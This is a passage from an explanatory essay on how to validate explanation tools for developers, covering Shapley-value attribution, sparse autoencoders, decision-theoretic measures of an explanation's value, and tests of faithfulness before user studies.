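# Validating model explanation tools for developers through user studies with practitioners

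## What explanation tools show developers and what it would mean to validate them

A developer who asks a language model for code has to decide whether to accept it. Explanation tools are meant to help with such decisions. To partly explain a model's output, they show people who build, test or maintain software which parts of the input counted most, or which concepts seem to have been active inside the model as it produced the answer. Researchers who make these tools often support them with user studies, in which practitioners try the tool on a task or rate it. These studies can support very different conclusions, depending on what the researchers measured.

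Suppose a developer wants a function that counts the vowels in a string. Her prompt describes the task, asks for uppercase and lowercase letters to be treated the same, and lists the letters to count as vowels. An explanation tool shows the prompt beside the generated code and shades each sentence green, using darker shades for sentences that had more influence on the code. The task description is dark green, while the list of vowels is almost white.

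*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, a tool that shades prompts like this, and points out that a pale requirement has two possible explanations. The model may have ignored the requirement, in which case the code may be wrong, or it may have been going to write the same code anyway, in which case the requirement was redundant. If the developer listed a, e, i, o and u, redundancy is more likely, since any model trained on English text would pick those letters unprompted. If she added y to the list, the code is probably wrong. The shading looks the same in both cases, so although it directs her to a sentence worth testing, she has to read the code or run it on the word "sky" to find out whether it is correct.

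### Two meanings of "feature"

Vitale and colleagues call the shaded sentences features, following a long-standing use of the word in machine learning for part of a model's input, such as a column in a table, a word, or one requirement in a prompt. In mechanistic interpretability, which explains models through their internal computations, a feature is something inside the model, but researchers disagree on what. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several meanings, including single neurons, directions in the space of a model's activity, and the nodes of circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the ambiguity to people confusing a representation with what it represents. For example, people use "feature" for both the internal component that responds to pictures of the Golden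 Gate Bridge and the bridge itself.

An *input feature* is a part of what the model receives, and an *internal feature* is a pattern of activity inside the model that seems to stand for a concept. A developer can see input features without a tool, and can delete one and run the model again. The difference matters for study design because someone has to find and name internal features before a participant sees them, and either step can go wrong.

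### Scoring the parts of a prompt

Feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one output. Many tools compute these scores using Shapley values, a 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Other researchers had applied Shapley values to predictive models before Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP method on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

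To compute Shapley values for the parts of a prompt, a tool needs a number, *v*(*S*), that scores what the model produces when given only some group *S* of those parts. FeatureSHAP deletes the other parts, runs the model again and measures how similar the new code is to the original, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. Suppose a prompt has two parts, "sort" and "reverse", and the value is 0 with neither part, 0.6 with "sort" alone, 0.2 with "reverse" alone and 1.0 with both. Adding "sort" raises the value by 0.6 if it comes first and by 0.8 if "reverse" is already there. The Shapley value of "sort" is its average contribution over all possible orders, which here is 0.7.

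| Order of arrival | "sort" adds | "reverse" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "sort", then "reverse" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "reverse", then "sort" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

For a prompt with *d* parts, which together make up the set *N*, the score of part *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the amount that part *i* adds to a group *S* that doesn't include it. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* when all the parts are put in random order. With two parts, both fractions equal one half, and the formula gives the 0.7 and 0.3 in the table.

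The scores sum to the total, so they are easy to display as shares. On its own, "sort" contributes 0.6 and "reverse" contributes 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the rule splits it evenly between them. A third of the score for "reverse" therefore depends on "sort" also being present, which the shading doesn't show.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: the scores account for the whole output, an absent part gets nothing, and a part that comes to contribute more, whatever else is present, never loses score. This is a good argument for the rule once *v* is fixed, but it doesn't help in choosing *v*. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they show it with a model that only multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1.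 They score the inputs by Integrated Gradients, a related method that adds up the model's sensitivity along a straight line from a reference point to the actual input. If both inputs are 0 at the reference point, each gets half the credit, but if the first is 1 and the second is 0, the second gets all of it. Both answers are valid because they compare the prediction with different reference points.

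The choice is just as awkward for a table. The model can't be expected to run on a row with no "age" value, so the tool has to fill the gap. It can draw ages from the whole dataset, or only from rows that resemble this one in the columns it keeps. The two procedures agree if the columns are independent, but columns in real tables seldom are.

FeatureSHAP's *v* measures likeness to the code the model wrote, whether or not that code works. Vitale and colleagues note that an output doesn't have to be correct to be explained. This bears directly on the developer's decision, because a requirement can score 0.7, show up dark green, and still have a bug in its implementation.

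Exact scores become impractical to compute as the number of parts grows, because the calculation needs a result for every possible group of parts: four for two parts, 256 for eight, and a 61-digit number for a prompt of 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). FeatureSHAP scores whole requirements instead of tokens partly for this reason and partly because developers do not reason one token at a time. When there are too many requirements for an exact calculation, the tool samples some of the groups and estimates the rest, which adds sampling error to the scores.

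LIME, introduced a year before SHAP in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also measures how the output changes when parts of the input are removed. It removes parts at random and gives more weight to altered inputs that stay close to the original. It then fits a small linear model to the results and presents the coefficients, usually for a handful of words, as the explanation. Its weights differ from SHAP's. Ribeiro and colleagues chose them by judgement, and Lundberg and Lee showed that such weights do not in general yield Shapley values. In the two-part prompt, suppose an input with one part missing counts half as much as the full prompt and the empty prompt counts a quarter as much. The best-fitting line then gives "sort" 0.73 and "reverse" 0.33, which no longer sum to 1. The ranking stays the same in this example, but it may not with more parts and stronger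 interactions.

### Looking inside with a sparse autoencoder

Attribution identifies which input features matter for an output, but not necessarily how the model uses them, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Other tools examine the model's internal features, and most of those that developers are likely to encounter rely on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that represents the model's activity using a few features at a time.

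The rewriting is done because single neurons are hard to interpret. One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and one concept often involves many neurons. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) gives an example small enough to follow in full, using a language model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology.

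1. They feed articles to the model and record its activity at one layer. For each token this is a list of 768 numbers.
2. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns the 768 numbers into 6,144 scores, one for each internal feature it can use.
3. The SAE keeps the 8 highest scores and sets the other 6,136 to zero.
4. The second half, the decoder, holds a fixed pattern of 768 numbers for every feature. It multiplies the 8 surviving patterns by their scores and adds them up, which gives an approximate copy of the original activity.
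5. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder so that the copy comes as close as possible to the original.

Kerrigan and colleagues use the design from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). In that paper's notation, the encoder turns the original activity *x* into a list of scores, *z* = TopK(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*x* − *b*)), and the decoder turns the scores into a copy of the activity, *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*. Training minimises the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*, and also sets the constant offset *b*.

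Kerrigan and colleagues name the features after this procedure, which does not itself use concepts such as sport. They collect the tokens on which a feature is active, read them in context and look for what they share. One feature turned out to respond to statistics from sporting events. Such a name is a guess about the feature, and a list of the feature's most striking examples tests it only weakly. A better test is whether the name predicts when the feature will be active on text that nobody used to choose the name.

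An inactive feature can also mislead developers. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S which stays inactive on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. A developer might wrongly conclude that the model had not detected the letter. They also report that when the same SAE is trained twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. An SAE's copy of the model's activity also loses information, which is then missing from the explanation. When Gao and colleagues in 2024 replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the copy from an SAE of 16 million features, the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

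### Faults in programs and faults in models

Developers often use explanations for debugging, which software engineering researchers were studying long before anyone explained neural networks. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso divided debugging into three activities. *Fault localization* means finding the statements responsible for a failure. *Fault understanding* means working out the root cause. *Fault correction* means deciding how to change the code to remove that cause.

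They made these distinctions because most research on automated debugging dealt only with localization and assumed what they call perfect bug understanding, meaning that a developer who looks at a faulty statement in isolation will recognise the fault and know how to repair it. In practice, developers trace how data moves through the program, inspect its state and run it again with other inputs. A tool that ranks the faulty line first saves them one part of this work, and perhaps not the longest part.

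As Barez and colleagues write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn", so the code that trains and runs a model can be flawless, with no faulty line to find, even when the model has learned something useless from its data. In 2016, for example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts outside its training data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

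Developers still have to localize, understand and correct the fault, but each activity has changed. Localizing the fault means finding the cue the model relies on, which the explanation does well here. Understanding it requires knowing that newsgroup messages carry headers, and recognizing that these reflect how the data came about and have nothing to do with religion. Correcting it means changing the data and retraining, and the result is hard to predict. The model may replace one faulty cue with another, whereas deleting a faulty line of code does not normally cause a new one to appear. Ribeiro and colleagues found that even without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often.

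The developer's vowel function is an ordinary program, so if it miscounts "sky", some line in it is at fault. But the shading describes how the model responded to her prompt. It may indicate that a requirement was missed, but it cannot show her which line is wrong.

### Five claims that a study might support

The makers of an explanation tool could want to show any of the following:

- The tool is easy to use.
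- People like it.
- People understand it, in the sense that they can state correctly what its output means.
- It is faithful: it reports accurately what drove the model's output.
- It improves decisions: people who have it accept, reject or repair the right things more often, or at lower cost, than people who do not.

A team about to adopt an explanation tool mostly wants better decisions. Studies often measure one of the other outcomes and leave readers to infer the rest, but that inference fails whichever outcome they measure.

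Ease of use is the simplest quality to separate from the others. If a random number generator replaced FeatureSHAP's calculation and the display kept its green shading, it would be just as easy to read but would contain no information about the model.

A developer may like an explanation tool that doesn't improve her decisions. Suppose she reviews ten generated functions, seven of them correct. Without the tool, she accepts five correct functions and one faulty one, so seven of her ten decisions are right. The tool's shading makes her more confident about everything, and with it she accepts six correct functions and two faulty ones. She is still right seven times out of ten, but she lets through two bugs instead of one. She may well prefer working this way, since she sends back two functions instead of four. A survey like the one Vitale and colleagues ran with 37 participants would record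 her approval but not the extra bug. Users can also separate liking a tool from trusting it. Some of the doctoral students who tried Kerrigan and colleagues' tool, for example, liked the interface but doubted the SAE behind it.

Even a developer who understands Shapley values perfectly can't draw a conclusion about the code from a score near zero, because she knows that the score fits both a requirement the model ignored and one that was redundant.

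An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not be useful to a developer. Even if FeatureSHAP's scores were exact, they would measure influence on the code, while the developer needs to know whether the code is right. An explanation could also be accurate and relevant but tell her something she already knows. Research on ordinary debugging offers some evidence that accurate pointers are not enough. Parnin and Orso gave developers a tool that ranks statements by how suspicious they are. More experienced developers found the fault faster with it on an easy task, but the same people gained nothing from it on a harder one.

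Research on SAEs makes a similar distinction. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and separate four questions: whether an SAE recovers the structure it should, whether people can interpret its features, whether an explanation built on those features is faithful, and whether that explanation is useful for a task. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. They add that a feature can be useful for steering a model even when the account of how it works is false. Similarly, a misleading highlight could prompt a developer to run a test she would otherwise have skipped, so better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful.

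An explanation tool that is easy to read, welcome, correctly understood and accurate is more likely to improve a developer's decisions. But the shading in the vowel example can have all four qualities and still change nothing if the developer would have tried "sky" anyway. Measuring these qualities is most valuable when a tool fails to improve decisions, because the results can show whether people could not operate it, misread it or were given a false explanation.

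Methodologists ask about three kinds of validity, whatever a study claims. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a study measures what its claim is about. Parnin and Orso saw a problem of this kind in their own field. Researchers treated the faulty statement's rank in a debugging tool's list as a measure of the tool's usefulness, but most developers Parnin and Orso observed did not go through the list in order. *Internal validity* is the degree to which the explanation produced the result, rather than some other difference between the groups or sessions. If everyone works first without the tool and then with it, practice alone could account for an improvement. *External validity* is the degree to which the result holds for people, tasks and tools outside the study. Parnin and Orso's 34 participants were graduate students, several of whom had worked in industry, and they debugged a Tetris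 game of 2,403 lines and an XML parser of 4,408. Testing more students on the same programs would not show how far the findings apply to someone who has maintained the same large system for ten years.

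## Naming the decision and working out how much an explanation could improve it

The claim that a tool "helps developers debug" is too vague to test. To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to specify which decision participants will make, what they are unsure of when they make it, and how to score the result. Before running the full study, they can then calculate how much anyone could gain from the explanation. If the possible gain is tiny, a null result is almost certain and is no evidence against the tool.

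### Writing the decision down

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025; revised for publication as Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) uses statistical decision theory to work out how much an explanation could improve a decision. Its framework breaks a decision task into a few parts. Suppose a team regularly trains new versions, or builds, of a model and has to decide which to release.

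| Part of the task | In the example |
|---|---|
| States: the facts that decide which action is right | The build is defective or sound |
| Actions | Accept or reject the build |
| Utility: a score for each action in each state | 1 for accepting a sound build or rejecting a defective one, otherwise 0 |
| Prior: how likely each state is before anyone looks at the case | 30 of every 100 builds are defective |
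| Signals: what the decision-maker sees, and how often it accompanies each state | A flag from an explanation tool, which fires on 80% of defective builds and 10% of sound ones |

Most goals can be specified in more than one way. For debugging, Hullman, Guo and Ustun suggest treating the repaired model as the action, the true labels of new data as the state, and the model's accuracy on that data as the utility. Researchers could instead reward developers for naming the concepts a model distinguishes. Both tasks are legitimate, but a developer who names every concept correctly may still be unable to improve the model.

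Participants also need to know how the researchers will score their answers. Otherwise, one may try to be right as often as possible while another tries above all to avoid releasing a defect, and their choices will differ even if neither has made a mistake. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can fault participants' decisions only if the study gave participants everything a perfectly rational person would need to find the best choice. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they reviewed, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, and only 10 of those 39 met this standard in even one condition.

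Researchers should compare a participant's choice with the best one available given what the participant knew at the time. Six of the 69 builds without a flag are defective. A participant who has only the flag to go on and accepts one of those six has made a good choice that turned out badly by chance.

### Three ways to value an explanation

The framework's *theoretic value* measures how much the information in a task is worth to an ideal reasoner, who knows the prior and how often each signal accompanies each state. This reasoner sees a signal *V*, works out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The average score is

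$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where *a* is the action, *s* the state and *u* the utility. With no signal, the reasoner has to take the same action every time and scores *R*<sub>∅</sub>. Always accepting is right for 70 builds in 100 and always rejecting for 30, so here *R*<sub>∅</sub> is 0.70.

The flag fires on 24 of the 30 defective builds and 7 of the 70 sound ones. Rejecting the flagged builds and accepting the others is right 24 + 63 = 87 times, a score of 0.87. If the flag is all the information there is about each build, the theoretic value is 0.87 − 0.70 = 0.17. In general it is

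$$\Delta_{\text{theoretic}} = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

where *X* is all the information in the input. The value is never negative, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, because an ideal reasoner can always ignore a signal. Real users can misread a signal or give it too much weight, and end up worse off.

Developers may already know much of what a tool could tell them. To allow for this, researchers record the decisions that people make without the explanation, *A*<sup>H</sup>, and calculate how well the ideal reasoner would do with those decisions as the only signal. The *human-complementary value* is what remains to be gained:

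$$\Delta_{\text{compl}} = R_X - R_{A^H} = \underbrace{\bigl(R_{A^H \cup Z} - R_{A^H}\bigr)}_{\text{from the explanation itself}} + \underbrace{\bigl(R_X - R_{A^H \cup Z}\bigr)}_{\text{from the rest of the input}}$$

Here *Z* is the explanation, and *A*<sup>H</sup> ∪ *Z* means that the reasoner sees both the human decision and the explanation.

Suppose that the developers, working alone, reject half of the defective builds and 10% of the sound ones. They judge 15 + 63 = 78 of the 100 builds correctly. An ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions could do no better than copy them, so *R*<sub>A<sup>H</sup></sub> is 0.78. Suppose also that the developers' errors are independent of the flag's, both among defective builds and among sound ones. The 100 builds then divide as follows.

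| Flag | Developers | Defective builds | Sound builds | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Reject | 12 | 0.7 | Reject |
| Fires | Accept | 12 | 6.3 | Reject |
| Does not fire | Reject | 3 | 6.3 | Accept |
| Does not fire | Accept | 3 | 56.7 | Accept |

Whenever the two disagree, the ideal reasoner scores higher by following the flag. Its score with both is therefore still 0.87, so the developers can improve by at most 0.09.

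Without independence, there may be more to gain. Suppose the developers catch all six defective builds that the flag misses, and wrongly reject only the seven sound builds that the flag also wrongly marks. Any unflagged build they reject is then defective. An ideal reasoner who used both the flag and the developers' judgments would score 0.93, which leaves 0.15 to gain. Whatever the overlap, the possible gain is at least 0.09, because the reasoner could always follow the flag alone. A team can check the overlap by asking developers to judge some builds whose condition it already knows.

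The *behavioural value* is the improvement that people actually achieve:

$$\Delta_{\text{behavioural}} = B - B_{\text{without}}$$

where *B* is their average score with the explanation and *B*<sub>without</sub> their average score when they see everything except the explanation. Researchers estimate it by assigning the explanation at random. If the developers score 0.80 with the tool, it has delivered 0.02 of a possible 0.09. Most of the useful information in the flag is going to waste, so a better display or some training might be worth trying. If only 0.02 had been available, the same result would mean that the developers had extracted everything the tool could offer.

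In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends calculating the theoretic value first, then the human-complementary value, and running the full experiment only if both are high. The second calculation requires data on people's unaided decisions but doesn't require a working explanation tool, so a small pilot can supply the data.

A preregistered experiment with 421 people gives this advice some support. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, asked participants to guess the prices of 12 houses and then revise their guesses after seeing a model's predictions. They used two models of nearly equal accuracy. The first used two house features whose names the researchers had disguised from participants, so it could add more to what people knew. The researchers calculated that the first model could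 cut the error by 4.61 percentage points and the second by 2.00. People's error fell by 6.24 points with the first model and 5.96 with the second. The first model helped more, as predicted, but the gap between the two was only about a tenth of the calculated gap.

Both reductions are also larger than the supposed maximum. This can happen because the calculation starts from an ideal reasoner who has already corrected any systematic bias in people's guesses, while actual participants could still improve by correcting that bias. The human-complementary value is therefore an upper limit on people's improvement only when their unaided decisions already make the best use of what they know, as they do in the builds example.

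### Why explanations can help people but not an ideal reasoner

The formula for theoretic value uses the input, *X*, instead of the explanation, *Z*. Hullman, Guo and Ustun chose *X* because an explanation computed from the input and the prediction provably adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both.

1. The explanation is a fixed function of the input *x* and the prediction *ŷ*, so *z* = *E*(*x*, *ŷ*).
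2. Anyone who knows *x* and *ŷ* can therefore compute *z*, whichever state is true. Its probability given *x*, *ŷ* and the state is 1.
3. It follows that *p*(*x*, *ŷ*, *z* | *s*) = *p*(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*, *s*) · *p*(*x*, *ŷ* | *s*) = *p*(*x*, *ŷ* | *s*).
4. By Bayes' rule, the reasoner assigns the same probability to each state with or without *z*, picks the same action and gets the same expected score: *R*<sub>X∪Ŷ∪Z</sub> = *R*<sub>X∪Ŷ</sub>.

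Hullman, Guo and Ustun reach the last step through a theorem that David Blackwell published in the 1950s. A signal produced by processing another, without further access to the true state, cannot be better than the original for any decision. This holds even if the processing adds random noise, so the result also covers tools that estimate Shapley values by sampling. Hullman explains in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the task therefore sets the upper limit on performance, and swapping one explanation method for another does not raise it.

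The proof assumes that the state is a fact about the case and that the model is fixed. It therefore does not cover an auditor who wants to know whether the model itself has a hidden fault. Two models can give the same answer to the same prompt while their internal activity differs, so a tool that reads this activity can supply evidence that the prompt and answer lack. Hullman, Guo and Ustun simulated an audit of this kind with SAE features.

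The proof assumes a reasoner with unlimited time and ability, so it doesn't make explanations pointless in the ordinary case. The code for the vowel function already determines what happens with the word "sky". An ideal reasoner would see this at once, but a developer with ten functions to review may not. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that computation can create usable information for an observer with limited computing power, even when it adds no information by the measures of classical information theory. Its examples include AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules alone. The rules contained everything in principle, but a person given only the rules would not play like AlphaZero.

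An explanation could help a developer extract evidence from the input. It could also help her judge when to trust a prediction, if she compares the input features the model relied on with those she would have used. Both uses require some prior knowledge. As Hullman, Guo and Ustun note, someone who has no idea how the features or the predictions relate to the truth has no basis for judging an explanation. Such a person would need to be told directly how likely the prediction is to be right.

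Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to make an answer checkable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification. Some experiments fit this view. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance on the AI when the mazes were easy, but they led people to accept fewer wrong answers on harder mazes, where following an explanation took much less effort than solving the maze.

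Hullman, Guo and Ustun reply that an explanation correlated with the truth can be useful even if it doesn't make anything checkable. The flag in the builds example is wrong 7 of the 31 times it fires, so it doesn't prove that any particular build is defective, but developers who followed it would make 87 right choices instead of 78. They could only know this from the flag's track record. A developer using an explanation tool for the first time has no such record, so verification may be the only safe way for her to use it.

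### Two earlier studies under the framework

Hullman, Guo and Ustun applied the framework to two older experiments with very different results. The first, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The model was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Some participants saw the model's prediction with a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the greatest weight. Others saw it with two similar reviews whose labels they knew, or with a heatmap of words chosen at random.

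In the second experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The researchers chose the reviews so that the model was right 84% of the time, close to unaided human accuracy. Participants saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw highlighted words or phrases supporting either the predicted label or both labels. An adaptive version highlighted evidence for both labels only when the model was unsure, and an expert version did the same with phrases a researcher had picked by hand.

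The reanalysis compares accuracy with and without each explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| | Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| | Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Predicted label | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| | Both labels | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| | Adaptive | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
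| | Expert | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Predicted label | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| | Both labels | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| | Adaptive | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| | Expert | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

The human-complementary values differ in the same direction. People's unaided judgements of hotel reviews captured only about a fifth of the available value, and the real heatmaps and the similar reviews could each supply between 26% and 39% of the rest on their own. For book and beer reviews, the explanations could add almost nothing to the information already in people's own decisions, except for highlighting for the predicted label on book reviews. Hullman, Guo and Ustun conclude that the framework would have predicted the failure of the sentiment explanations before anyone ran the study.

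This is plausible, but they made the prediction after the results were known, and it leaves out one of the ways an explanation can improve decisions under the framework. An explanation that carries little information by itself might still help people use more of the information in the text. Bansal and colleagues had picked unambiguous reviews, and people who saw only the prediction and its confidence scored 0.89 on the beer reviews. A careful reader could probably have done better, so an explanation could have helped by drawing attention to the right sentence. The calculation shows that the highlights gave participants little new information, but it could not rule out this kind of help.

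The gain from random heatmaps is harder to explain by the information they provide. They contain no information about whether a review is fake, yet accuracy rose by 0.07, and the interval overlaps heavily with the one for real heatmaps. Lai and Tan's data suggest that this happened because participants followed the model more often when they saw any heatmap, even a random one, and the model was far more accurate than they were. Participants who saw no explanation but read that the model was about 87% accurate did slightly better (74.6%) than those with real heatmaps (72.5%). A positive behavioural value therefore does not show that people learned anything from an explanation, which is one reason to include a placebo condition.

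The calculated limits are also less exact than the formulas suggest. Every review is different, so an ideal reasoner fitted to the data could memorise which ones were fake and appear to score perfectly. To prevent this, Hullman, Guo and Ustun group similar texts together and check that the groups predict equally well on reviews held back from the fitting. They warn that the calculated limit is a true upper limit only if participants also see the grouped material. Participants in the two older studies read the original reviews, so in principle they could have beaten the calculated limit.

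### Unknown costs, private knowledge and missing answers

The builds example scores every right choice equally, but few teams would consider releasing a defective model and delaying a sound one equally bad. Suppose a team loses 5 points for accepting a defective build and 1 point for rejecting a sound one. Scoring the same 100 builds this way gives quite different results.

| Policy | Right choices | Total cost |
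|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 70 | 150 |
| Reject everything | 30 | 70 |
| Developers alone | 78 | 82 |
| Flag alone | 87 | 37 |
| Reject if either the flag or the developers object | 83.7 | 28.3 |

Working alone, the developers now do worse than a rule that rejects everything. Their judgement still adds value when combined with the flag, although it added none when only the number of right choices counted. Improving accuracy to 0.80 could even increase the cost. If developers with the tool wrongly rejected only one sound build but caught only 11 defective ones, they would be right 80 times, but the cost would rise from 82 to 96.

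When the costs are uncertain, Hullman, Guo and Ustun propose a worst-case calculation. With two states and two actions, costs affect the decision only by setting the threshold for how likely a defect must be before the team would reject the build. Researchers can calculate a signal's value at every threshold and report the lowest figure. This is a severe test. A flagged build has a 77% chance of being defective and an unflagged one a 9% chance, so a team with a threshold of 5% would reject every build regardless of the flag. The flag has no value to that team, so its worst-case value is zero. Restricting the calculation to thresholds the team might hold would be more informative. The method is better suited to comparing tools, since a team can choose a tool that is at least as good as the others at every threshold without first agreeing on the costs.

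Developers may also know things that appear nowhere in the model's input, such as that a data supplier changed its format last week. In that case *R*<sub>X</sub> is no longer the upper limit. Hullman, Guo and Ustun test for private knowledge by checking whether an ideal reasoner does better with people's decisions added to the input. If so, they use the combined score as the limit. But an accept-or-reject decision captures very little of what someone knows. A developer may have noticed the format change and accepted the build anyway because she did not realise that it mattered. Her decision would not reveal this knowledge, but an explanation showing that the model relies on the affected column might prompt her to use it. The calculation would then underestimate how much the tool could help her.

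The approach depends on knowing the right answer for each case in the study. Researchers can check whether a function counts the vowels in "sky" correctly, but reviewers might disagree about whether it is easy enough to maintain, and possibly none of them would be wrong. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out ambiguous reviews. That made their scores meaningful, but their results may not apply to ambiguous cases.

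An explanation can also reveal that the researchers chose the wrong measure of success. The newsgroup classifier, for example, did well on new posts because they also had message headers. If a study scored developers by accuracy on similar posts, removing the headers could count as a bad decision, even though the explanation had exposed a real fault. Hullman agrees that a fuller account of explanations should cover cases in which the decision problem may be wrong. The researchers could score the repaired model on posts about religion from outside the newsgroups, but they would know to do this only if they already suspected the headers.

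## Checking that the explanation is true to the model before recruiting anyone

Participants in a user study can judge whether an explanation makes sense to them, but they usually can't judge whether it is true to the model, because the explanation is their only view of what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either without the other.

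Suppose the model ignores the developer's list of vowels, but a faulty tool shades the list dark green. She expects the list to matter, so the shading looks right to her. An accurate tool would leave the list pale, and she might take that for a mistake. If researchers asked her to rate both tools, she could easily rate the faulty one higher. Vitale and colleagues measured faithfulness in their survey by asking participants whether the darkest parts of a prompt were the most important to the output. Participants could answer only from their own idea of what should have mattered.

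*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language models explained their own incorrect answers and people still found the explanations convincing.

Researchers can avoid depending on such impressions by checking the explanation first, with tests that need computing time but no participants.

### Adding something that cannot matter

One way to catch a false explanation is to add a useless part to a prompt and see whether the tool gives it credit. Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP like this:

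1. They insert a sentence of nonsense, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar, at a random place in a programming prompt.
2. They run the model again and keep the case only if the output is exactly the same as before.
3. They calculate scores for the extended prompt. The scores sum to 1, and the nonsense should get close to 0.

When a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, wrote the code, FeatureSHAP gave the nonsense part of the prompt an average score of 0.011, while random scoring gave it 0.168. Random scoring is an easy baseline to beat. It divides the credit equally on average, so 0.168 only means that a typical prompt had about six parts.

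In a harder version, the extra part comes from another prompt in the same benchmark, such as an instruction to implement binary search in a prompt about strings. Here Vitale and colleagues added a second competitor, GPT-5-mini, which guessed the scores from the prompt and the output without running the model it was supposed to explain.

| Task and model | Added part | Cases | FeatureSHAP | GPT-5-mini's guess | Random |
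|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Nonsense | 245 | 0.011 | – | 0.168 |
| Writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Borrowed | 114 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
| Writing code, GPT-4.1-nano | Borrowed | 54 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.163 |
| Summarising code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Borrowed | 119 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.163 |

FeatureSHAP did significantly better than the guesser in six of the eight combinations of task and model, with no significant difference in the other two. But the guesser came close in all eight, and its scores reflect only what looks relevant to a reader, so an explanation can do well on this test by being merely plausible.

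The test also doesn't measure how a tool divides credit among the genuine parts. If FeatureSHAP swapped the scores of the task description and the vowel list, the nonsense would still get the same score. Vitale and colleagues therefore call low scores for irrelevant parts "necessary but not sufficient".

Even "necessary" is a little too strong, because step 2 checks the output only for the full prompt, while a Shapley value also averages over prompts with parts missing. For example, the zebra sentence in the earlier prompt with "sort" and "reverse" might change nothing except when only "reverse" is missing, where it raises the similarity from 0.6 to 0.7. Its exact Shapley value would then be 0.1 × 1/6, or about 0.017. A tool that reported this would be right, so a mean of 0.011 need not contain any error.

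The filter also makes the sample unusual. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, it kept 245 of the coding benchmark's 1,140 tasks, those on which the model completely ignored a distraction. FeatureSHAP's accuracy on the other tasks is unknown.

### Removing something that should matter

To test the scores of the genuine parts, researchers can delete what the explanation highlights and measure how much the output changes. They can also keep only the highlighted parts and measure how much of the output remains. The two tests can favour opposite explanations, even though they sound similar.
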